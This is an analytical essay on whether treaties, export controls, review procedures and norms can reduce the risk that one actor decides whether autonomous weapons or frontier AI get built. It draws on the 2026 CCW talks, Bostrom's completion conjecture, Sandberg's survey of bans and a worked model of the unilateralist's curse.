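# Can regulation reduce the risk that one decision-maker determines whether dangerous AI or robotic weapons are built?

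## What does it mean for one decision-maker to determine what gets built?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (autonomous weapon) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. Both could do great harm, and people have proposed or adopted restrictions on them such as treaties, export controls, official review procedures, refusals by companies to supply, and looser norms about what is acceptable. One worry behind these restrictions is about who decides whether a dangerous capability gets built. This worry can be stated as an argument with four steps.

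1. No law of nature forbids the capability.
2. Some actors are able to build it, or soon will be.
3. Nothing apart from human choices settles whether it comes to exist.
4. Whether it exists therefore turns on what the able actors choose, and possibly on what a single one of them chooses.

An able actor here is a state, company, group or person with the knowledge, parts and money to build the capability, whether or not it wants to or has permission.

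We know step 1 is true for autonomous weapons, because radar-guided guns that find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves have protected warships since the 1970s. For AI far more capable than today's models, step 1 is an assumption that we could confirm only by building such a system.

Step 3 is consistent with laws, budgets and markets settling much of what people build, because these work through people's decisions. A law stops a factory only if a manager obeys it or an inspector closes the gates, and a budget is a decision by a legislature. The argument therefore covers regulation, which consists of choices by some people that change what other people can do or want to do.

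The gap is in step 4, because an outcome can depend on human choices without depending on a single choice. A large dam, for example, gets built only if ministries, banks and several thousand workers agree to it. To conclude that there is a single decision-maker, the argument needs a further premise about how the choices combine. Either of two quite different premises would be enough.

### Any one of many, or one for all

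Suppose that n actors can build something, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be their yes-or-no decisions.

If each actor can build alone, the capability exists when c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ is yes. If forty workshops can each fit a cheap drone with software that finds and attacks people, and thirty-nine decline, the weapon will still exist if the fortieth builds it. The owner of that workshop needs no authority over the others, and may have gone ahead because he is the least careful of the forty. The risk that at least one of several able actors builds something the others would rightly have left unbuilt is called *unilateral risk*. The UN human rights office raised a similar concern, according to the Turkish outlet Anews, when it warned that without a prohibition, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations.

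Suppose n equals 1. One company has trained a model that no rival can match for a year, and its chief executive alone decides whether to train a stronger one. This is *concentration risk*: the risk that so few actors can build a capability that one of them decides for everyone. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, raised this concern in September 2026 when he spoke of the "almost unlimited power" that a "handful of men" hold over AI, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported.

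In the workshop case, any one workshop's decision to build is enough, and no particular workshop's agreement is necessary. In the company case, the company's decision is both enough and necessary. This matters because the obvious way to reduce the risk from the workshops, cutting the number of actors able to build, moves towards the company case. Going from forty actors to one removes thirty-nine chances that somebody goes ahead, but it also leaves the whole decision to one actor. How much each removal helps depends on how likely the actors are to go ahead and how much they tend to make the same mistakes.

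In another arrangement, the capability exists only if c₁ and c₂ are both yes, so either party can stop it and neither can build it alone. *Independent approval* works this way because it requires consent from someone who judges the case separately and whom the applicant cannot overrule or remove. But approval normally binds one actor at a time. If each of the forty workshops needed two signatures, the weapon would still exist as soon as any one workshop obtained both.

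A single decision-maker can also block regulation when a rule needs everyone's consent, just as one is enough to get a weapon built. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a restriction that most others want.

Some actors able to build these weapons dispute the word "rightly" in the definition of unilateral risk. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw big advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions. If he is right, a lone builder does not wrong the others. Concentration risk exists whether or not he is right, because an actor who decides for everyone can build or refuse to build without giving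 a say to those who would gain or those who would suffer.

### Autonomous weapons and frontier models

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems agreed in September 2026 on a characterisation of these weapons in a non-binding text. The version that InfoCom quotes describes an autonomous weapon as one weapon, or several operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention.

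"Engage" means attack, but "identify" is more ambiguous. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, explained after an earlier session that some delegates took it to mean recognising a person or object that fits a target profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile itself. On the second reading, a weapon would count only if it wrote its own description of what to attack, which would exclude many systems.

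In a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, hours before adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how delegates should read the paragraph. He said that whether a system meets the characterisation depends on what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and did not adopt them. A weapon can also meet the characterisation when people choose the category of target. If soldiers set it to attack tanks and the weapon determines which tanks, it is still an autonomous weapon. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that the soldiers have picked out themselves. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also covered systems used only to damage objects or cause injury, despite the word "lethal".

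The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, chooses the target and decides to fire, perhaps from another continent. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews points out. The US Defense Department makes a similar distinction in its Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, notes that an operator under the directive is always a person. A second machine that approved the first machine's targets would presumably not count as an operator.

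Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. According to TechSpot, Bullfrog, a gun turret from the American firm Allen Control Systems, can detect, identify and track targets by itself and then presents them to an operator, who approves the shot. The company says software protections prevent the turret from firing on its own. Whether a capability test covers such a weapon depends on whether "capable" means with those protections on or off, which the chair's remarks leave unclear. The answer matters less for counting how many actors could build an autonomous weapon, because anyone who can alter that software is much closer to having one than someone starting from nothing.

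According to Varella, several delegations pointed out in 2025 that characterising a weapon as autonomous does not ban it. They wanted a broad description, with the prohibitions in a separate part of the text.

The definition of a frontier AI model depends on rank, whereas the function that makes a weapon autonomous stays the same. "General-purpose" means that a model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents or planning a task, and "frontier" means that few or no other models do it better. A model at the frontier this year may fall well behind it next year. Only a few actors are at the frontier at any moment, more or less by definition, but the number able to reach a *fixed* level of capability tends to grow as know-how spreads and hardware improves. Concentration risk therefore arises most naturally at the frontier, and unilateral risk at levels of capability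 that the frontier has already passed.

A single decision can also turn one risk into the other. A company that alone controls an AI model can publish the model's trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter this *open-weight model*, and the company cannot take the parameters back.

Anews notes that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, and those that do may need far less than a frontier model. So a rule that limited frontier AI to very few actors could leave about as many actors able to build autonomous weapons as before.

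### Who decides inside an actor

The decision-maker is the person within a state, company or armed group whose approval determines whether a weapon or AI system is built. In a government, this may be the head of government, who orders a programme, or an official who must approve a weapon before development begins. In a company, it is often the chief executive, whatever the board's formal powers. In an armed group, it may be one commander with a supply of drones and someone who can program them.

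Few engineers can build a frontier model or a weapon system alone, so one engineer's decision to proceed is seldom enough at the start of a project. It may be enough near the end, when one person with access to a finished model can copy its parameters, and one person with the right access can remove a software lock like Bullfrog's. An engineer's refusal stops a project only if the employer cannot find a replacement.

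The number of actors able to build dangerous AI or robotic weapons can differ from the number of decision-makers. A state counts as one actor even if its weapon programme needs the consent of a legislature and an independent reviewer, which means several people can refuse. If a president can dismiss everyone who objects, the state has only one decision-maker.

### Able, willing and permitted

An actor is *able* to build if it has the knowledge, parts and money, *willing* if it would choose to, and *permitted* if no rule that applies to it forbids the project. An actor can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a drone maker may be able and permitted to build but unwilling, while an armed group that cares little about permission may be willing but unable.

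An actor that is able and willing to build dangerous AI or robotic weapons can do so without permission. A prohibition therefore works only by reducing its willingness or its ability. The actor may become unwilling because it fears punishment or disgrace, or unable because someone seizes its equipment or cuts off its suppliers. Different kinds of regulation start with one or the other.

| Kind of regulation | Acts first on | Leaves in place |
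|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban on development or possession | Permission, for the states that join | Know-how, and states outside the treaty |
| Rule on use alone | Permission to use | Every able builder, and permission to build |
| Export control or other supply control | Ability of the buyers it targets | Ability of the supplier, and of buyers with another source |
| Government review procedure | Permission inside one government | Every other actor |
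| Norm | Willingness | Ability |
| Company refusal | The company's own willingness | Rival suppliers |

A *supply control* restricts access to parts, materials, chips, software or know-how. It is the most direct way to reduce the number of actors able to build dangerous AI or robotic weapons. It is also the kind of regulation most likely to increase concentration risk, because it leaves fewer actors with the capability, and the state that grants the licences normally keeps it. A treaty ban can also reduce the number of actors able to build them, but only if states add inspections or destroy stocks and factories. Unlike an export licence, a treaty ban treats its parties alike.

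A review procedure can increase the number of people who must agree before an actor builds dangerous AI or robotic weapons, but only if the reviewer is independent in the sense above. If the minister who wants a project can dismiss the official reviewing it, the minister still effectively decides alone. Review does not change how many actors are able to build these weapons.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, which may restrain actors without any legal penalty. Norms take little effort to maintain and can influence people whom no inspector visits. But they are weak against unilateral risk, because the actor who goes ahead is likely to be the one who least shares the expectation. A company's refusal to supply a customer has a similar limit, since it denies the customer a capability only if the customer can't buy it elsewhere or make it.

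Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons concerns rules on their use, which do not change how many actors can build them. If states agreed never to launch an autonomous weapon against people, every state and company able to build one would still have its designs, suppliers and engineers, and none would lose permission to build, test or stockpile such weapons.

The September 2026 text leans toward permitting development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) objected that the final version had lost its references to design and development. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said his government understood that nothing in the report affects states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the text covers measures to reduce risk at various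 stages of a weapon's life cycle, but requiring developers to build a weapon carefully still allows them to build it. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target humans directly. Because the rule includes "designed", a developer could break it before anyone used the weapon.

Rules on use will make some actors less willing to build a weapon they are able to build, because a weapon that nobody may lawfully use is a poor investment. This effect may be large, but it lasts only as long as the actor expects to keep the rule. If a government has built the weapon for a permitted purpose, such as defense against missiles, a later government or a commander who is losing a war could decide to use it for a prohibited one. That decision may take only one order, because it no longer requires years of development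 and the cooperation of a whole industry.

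## If no law of nature forbids a capability, will someone build it?

Writers on dangerous technology often assume that people will sooner or later build whatever they can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave this assumption its best-known form, the *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

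A capability here is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean by air, whatever machine they use. Bostrom points out that people can obtain a capability without using it. The conjecture sets no date, so no delay, however long, could refute it. Bostrom calls the conjecture a bolder version of the expectation that people will eventually obtain *most* of the important capabilities open to them.

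People have already built autonomous weapons, such as the naval guns of the 1970s. It is still an open question whether anyone will build harder ones, such as a swarm of drones that could hunt down chosen people across a whole city, or AI far more capable than today's models.

### From possible to built

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. He answers the second possibility by suggesting that general progress makes a neglected project steadily easier, until a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the person pouring decides where the first piles form but the box eventually fills.

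Comparing research to sand assumes that someone will want the capability. Sand slides into the corners under its own weight, but research reaches a capability only if someone wants it enough to make the last tiny effort. So the fact that a capability is physically possible doesn't imply that someone will build it, unless research and the desire for that capability both last long enough.

It may be easy to find someone who wants a given capability. Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the desire for a technology may come from one person or a small group, and that technological abilities have generally become easier to acquire and more widespread. How long the technology will take to build is much less certain. One of his examples is the mechanical calculating machine that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, more than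 160 years later, but workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so physics was probably not the main obstacle.

Whether someone is almost certain to build a weapon eventually depends on how the chance changes from year to year. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone builds a given weapon, the chance that it exists after 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and this approaches 100% over time. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% but halves every decade, because norms against the weapon strengthen and people lose interest, the chance that anyone *ever* builds it is only about 33%. The conjecture holds only if the yearly chance does not shrink this fast. Falling costs tend to raise that chance, so people who want a weapon to stay unbuilt have to keep working to offset the effect.

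### Attempts to stop a technology

Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or restrain technologies. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of advanced encryption because it was worried about criminals and national security. The controls largely failed, since anyone with the code could easily carry or send it abroad, and global trade over the Internet was growing. File sharing is still viable despite heavy prosecution around the world. Innovation in file sharing seems to have slowed, but Sandberg attributes this to cheap and convenient streaming.

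Drug crime has perhaps received more legal attention than any other type of crime, yet people still widely make and use recreational drugs. The bans drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals found a new way to synthesise fentanyl and designed new drugs to evade the restrictions. Sandberg infers that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because researchers and businesses mostly try to obey the law and criminals have already broken it. This pattern is bad for unilateral risk, because a ban may stop the most careful builders first while less careful ones continue.

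American rules on embryo research had mixed results, though Sandberg lists them among the less successful attempts. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 barred federal research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, and a 2001 policy allowed work on 61 existing embryonic stem cell lines. The federal government withdrew from much of the field, but private funders carried on, and state governments contributed money to keep the research from moving overseas.

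Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and the ban appears to have succeeded. Sandberg thinks this is because very few people want the technology. If so, the ban may have contributed little. The 2006 American law on online gambling is more impressive because many people wanted to gamble. It stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, and although some people got round it, a market aimed at Americans did not grow. Sandberg also counts some weapons treaties as successes, including those on blinding lasers and military weather modification.

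Sandberg concludes from these cases that bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible (or the use is obvious), when few people or none want the technology, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans was completely effective. Sandberg doesn't say whether a ban needs all three favourable conditions, and cloning suggests that low demand may be enough. He also drew the conditions from the cases they are meant to explain, so they are more useful as a checklist than for predicting whether a new ban will work.

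People also leave technologies alone without a ban. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects cases of delay and abandonment. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb was never carried out. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Elsewhere Maas says his survey covers about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

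Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they rarely hear of the weapons that were never built. He may well be right, but he accepts that some governments abandoned projects because they thought them too costly or unworkable. Many of his cases also concern a single design, whereas the conjecture is about capabilities. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet, and France dropped its hovertrains, but Russia now has the internet and France has fast trains. Teller's bomb is better evidence against the conjecture because nobody has obtained that capability by another route, although only a few decades have passed.

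### Would a ban on autonomous weapons meet Sandberg's conditions?

Sandberg's conditions are easy to apply to autonomous weapons, although he does not discuss them. Whether the infrastructure is visible depends on the weapon. A warship with automatic guns needs a shipyard, which satellites can see, but a small drone needs only a workshop. The part that makes the drone autonomous is software, so two drones from the same production line can look identical even if only one needs an operator to choose the target. The use isn't obvious either, because the wreckage after a strike may not show whether a person chose the target.

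*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to enabling technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine rather than to specific weapons. If the comparison is right, inspectors looking for autonomous weapons would have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to watch.

Demand is strong among at least some governments. Russia openly says these weapons have advantages, which governments do not say about cloning. But demand probably varies by type. Many armed forces want automatic defence against missiles, while fewer may want weapons designed to target people, the kind the ICRC proposed to prohibit. A ban limited to types that few armies want would be more likely to last.

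The third condition, an authority able to stop every builder, is clearly absent. Any party to the CCW can block a ban, and if one passed, each party would have to enforce it within its own territory. Such an authority may also be undesirable, because it would itself be a single decision-maker. If it could exempt itself from the ban, it would reduce unilateral risk but create concentration risk.

Frontier AI fits the first condition better than small drones do, since training a frontier model takes a large and expensive data centre. But it fits the second condition badly. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long, uncertain path to any benefit and no profitable uses along the way, but AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. Sandberg thinks AI is so desirable that making it safe is a more plausible way to avoid the danger than banning it.

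### Technological determinism

One explanation for strong demand is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie rejects this view in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He finds that the history of technology is full of competing plans and projects, and that the winner looks like the natural next step only in hindsight. An early lead attracts users, money and research, which improve the technology while its rivals stagnate, so the winner may be the best as a result of winning.

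MacKenzie adds that believing a prediction about a technology can help make it come true. His example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on the most advanced chips, which held partly because companies planned and invested on the assumption that it would. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who likewise think that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences even if determinism is false. Such a belief is dangerous when the technology is a weapon, because if every actor able to build it is sure that a rival will, each has a reason to build it first.

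Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, holds a more moderate form of determinism. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), a podcast interview, he argued that military and economic competition selects technologies. When one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Individuals can choose freely at each step, but the groups that choose not to adopt have less and less influence. Dafoe's employer is in such a competition, which gives him a close view of it but also an interest in thinking that holding back is futile.

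Political scientists have tested part of this idea. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that states adopt technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. According to PoliSciData's summary, they found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption. This timing supports a causal link, but with only one international system to observe, it is hard to rule out other worldwide changes as the cause. Adopting a technology is also different from inventing it. If Milner and Solstad are right, states would face less pressure to adopt new weapons in a world with one dominant state, but concentration risk would be higher.

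MacKenzie and Dafoe could both be right, because their accounts apply at different scales. MacKenzie's can explain why laser gyroscopes beat mechanical ones in aircraft navigation, and Dafoe's why no major air force would do without accurate navigation. Dafoe's account is also narrower than Bostrom's conjecture, because competition selects only capabilities that bring an advantage, and it puts less pressure on an actor that can verify that its rivals are holding back.

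### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

An actor can build a weapon only while it knows how, and it can lose that knowledge. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish *explicit knowledge*, which people can write down and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, which they cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass on tacit knowledge through practice, and it is lost if everyone who has it dies before anyone else learns it. They argue that if people stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". People could still make them again, but they would have to repeat much of the original work.

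The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Soviet designers then copied the American bomb from a detailed diagram and description that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

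MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American nuclear weapons laboratories. Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful, and that computer programs with up to a million lines of code did not replace experienced judgement. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and failed.

This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They point out that Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skills explain only part of the four years. Some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to say that experience was irreplaceable. The first test explosions of the later nuclear states all seem to have worked, which is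 surprising if tacit knowledge matters a great deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

In a secret American exercise called the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They succeeded, which suggests that the design alone is not much of a barrier, though a design leaves out most of the engineering done at Los Alamos.

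More recent work treats lost skills as one part of a larger process. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as "unmaking" a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, so that a state would find it hard to return to nuclear weapons.

The need for tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier to autonomous weapons. Target-recognition software is explicit knowledge, and a copy works as well as the original even for someone who could not have written it. Fitting it to a drone takes skill, but civilian drone makers and hobbyists will preserve most of that skill whatever armies do. Training a frontier AI model may depend more on the judgement of a few people, which would help limit, for a while, how many actors could do it. But others can use an open-weight model without learning to train one.

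### What delay is worth

Even if someone will eventually build a dangerous technology, the harm it does depends partly on which other technologies exist by then. Bostrom introduced the idea of *differential technology development*, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Sandberg gives the example of quantum computers, which could one day break nearly all current encryption. Researchers are racing to deploy quantum-resistant encryption before the computers become that powerful. If they succeed, quantum computers will do much less damage than if the computers had come first.

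If a dangerous weapon arrives in year 10 and a good defence in year 16, people are exposed for six years. Delaying the weapon by four years reduces that to two, provided the delay doesn't also hold up the defence. A safeguard is also more likely to work if it is introduced early. In the 1960s the US government ordered code locks for nuclear weapons that already existed, but the armed forces resented the locks and were slow to fit them, and by one account the codes may have been all zeros.

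The dangers of autonomous weapons are hard to separate from the protection they offer. The best defence against a swarm of drones may be a gun that aims and fires by itself, so restricting autonomous weapons could delay the defence too. People also have a poor record of predicting which side a technology will help. Sandberg recalls that Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber.

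AI poses a similar difficulty. Sandberg expects disaster if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, which is a reason to delay it while safety research catches up. But he also gives the opposing argument that safe and very capable AI could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so each year of delay would leave them exposed for longer.

The effect of a delay also depends on who has to wait. If everyone able to develop the capability stops for four years, researchers gain that time to work on protection and nobody gets further ahead. But a rule that holds back everyone except the leader gives the leader up to four more years in which it alone decides what to build.

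### Which premise survives

The claim that someone will build everything physics allows is unproven, and nobody can ever disprove it because it has no deadline. A narrower claim is much more plausible. Someone will probably build a capability, whatever the rules are, if research continues, the capability gives its owners an advantage over rivals, and small groups can build it cheaply without anyone noticing. Sandberg makes nearly the same prediction about "lightweight" deadly technologies.

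Small autonomous drones bring an advantage and can be built cheaply and unnoticed, so a rule that had to prevent all of them would almost certainly fail, though it might still reduce the number of builders or slow them down. Frontier AI also brings an advantage, but nobody can yet build it cheaply and unnoticed, so the few actors able to build it can still choose whether and when to do so.

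## How does the number of able actors change the risk?

Suppose that ten actors can each build a dangerous weapon, that all ten want what is best for the world, and that each decides for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the weapon may still be built even if it does more harm than good. Actors make mistakes when they judge whether something is worth building, and the one that overestimates its value the most is the most likely to go ahead. Because of this *unilateralist's curse*, unilateral risk grows with the number of able actors, even if they all mean well.

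In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the costs outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

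### The formula

Let V be the true value of a project to the world, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates this value as V + d, where d is a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The actors' errors are independent of one another, and the project has the same value whoever carries it out.

If the project is harmful, an actor wrongly goes ahead when its error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that a given actor makes this mistake is then

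p = 1 − F(−V).

Each actor declines with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N decline with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and in every other case at least one goes ahead. So the probability that someone carries out the harmful project is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then makes the mistake of going ahead only if its error is above 1, which has a probability of about 15.9%. The chance that at least one actor does so rises to about 29% with two actors, 50% with four, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

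An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that P, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead, approaches 100% as the number of able actors, N, grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the project is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look good. In that case, nobody ever goes ahead.

Under the formula, a supply control that cuts the number of able actors from twenty to ten reduces the chance that at least one builds the weapon from 97% to only 82%. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last few actors, when concentration risk is growing fastest. A control that leaves a dozen able actors may still delay the weapon or reduce how many of them build it, but it does little to prevent at least one from doing so.

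### Two approvals inside each actor

Another way to reduce P is to make each actor less likely to go ahead by mistake. Suppose each actor needs two independent approvals. Bostrom and colleagues do not calculate this case, so the figures for it below are an extension of their model.

The basic arithmetic appeared earlier in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), which compares two ways an organisation with two reviewers can choose projects. If either reviewer can accept a project, the chance of acceptance is p(2 − p), which equals 1 − (1 − p)², the formula above for two actors. If both must accept it, the chance is p². *The Architecture of Economic Systems* concludes more generally that organisations of the first kind accept more bad projects, while those of the second kind reject more good ones.

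If each actor needs two independent approvals, it wrongly goes ahead with probability 0.159², or about 2.5%. For ten such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰, or about 22.5%. This is lower than the 29% chance with only two actors who each need a single approval. The table also gives the chance that a good project, with a true value of +1, goes ahead.

| Able actors | Harmful project, one approval | Harmful project, two approvals | Good project, one approval | Good project, two approvals |
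|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.5% | 84.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 5.0% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 9.7% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 22.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 39.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A second approval can block a good project, because the second approver can also be wrong about it. A lone actor carries out the good project 84% of the time with one approval and 71% of the time with two. When there are many actors, the second approval rarely prevents the project, since one of them will very probably get both approvals. Extra approvals are therefore most likely to prevent something useful from being built when only one company or state can build it.

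The benefit of a second approver depends on how independent they are of the first. If the second always follows the first, each actor's chance of a mistake stays at 15.9%, and the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead stays at 82%. Approvers who read the same briefing or share a profession will fall between this case and full independence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance for ten actors is about 48%.

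The risk also depends on whether every actor adopts the rule. If nine of the ten require two approvals and the tenth requires only one, the chance rises from 22.5% to 33%. If five require only one, it is 63%. A government can impose a second approval on its own officials and companies, but not on a rival government.

### When any one actor can block

The curse also applies when a good project needs everyone's consent, because a single actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he stays dead.

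Giving every state a veto creates the same mathematical problem in reverse. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and each of ten states has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one will block it 82% of the time. The CCW's consensus rule gives a veto to each of its 128 parties, including Russia. If they all judged independently, with the same chance of error, they would almost never adopt such a treaty.

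States may block a treaty because it would hurt them, even if they judge its value to the world correctly. According to Bostrom and colleagues, some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council presumably reflect national interests, but others may reflect a different view of the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks.

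### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* was about to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the curse. They say that probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and that each had decided not to reveal it.

The US government asked a court to stop publication. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told the court that the article would benefit the country by showing that secrecy did not make it secure. The government replied that the article would help other countries build the bomb. After reading the experts' sworn statements, the judge, Robert Warren, concluded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter. The model describes this kind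 of disagreement.

Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because building one takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. By his count, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. He offered both sides mediation by a panel of five, but this did not settle the dispute. He then issued an injunction against the magazine.

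The injunction stopped only one publisher. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists wrote to a senator to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described the mechanism in his own letter, which the *Madison Press Connection* printed in September. The government gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

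The case differs from the model in some ways. The publishers' decisions were probably not independent, because the lawsuit drew attention to the secret and gave other newspapers a cause to defend. It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say, and people still dispute whether any more countries have built a hydrogen bomb.

The model fits decisions to publish better than decisions to build. One publication is enough to reveal a secret, and it hardly matters who publishes it. The same is true when one of several companies with similar AI models releases its model's parameters. The danger from autonomous weapons depends heavily on who builds them, and a tenth builder adds to it even if nine others have already built them.

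### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for actors who care about the common good. Each should become less willing to act or block alone, until the group is no longer biased towards acting or blocking. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to talk to each other. Sharing evidence can correct mistakes that come from missing information. But the actors may not know who the others are, and the evidence may be dangerous to share, as it was with the hydrogen bomb. People also often disagree even after seeing the same facts. Governments with secret weapons programmes can hardly talk to each other about them.

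An actor can also set a higher threshold. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if all the others decline, so it should ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has judged it bad. Careful bidders at auctions similarly offer less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold on the assumption that the true values of projects also follow a standard normal distribution. With two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and with four actors the threshold is 1. If four actors use that threshold, the chance that one of them carries out the harmful project in the example falls from 50% to about 9%. A good project with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

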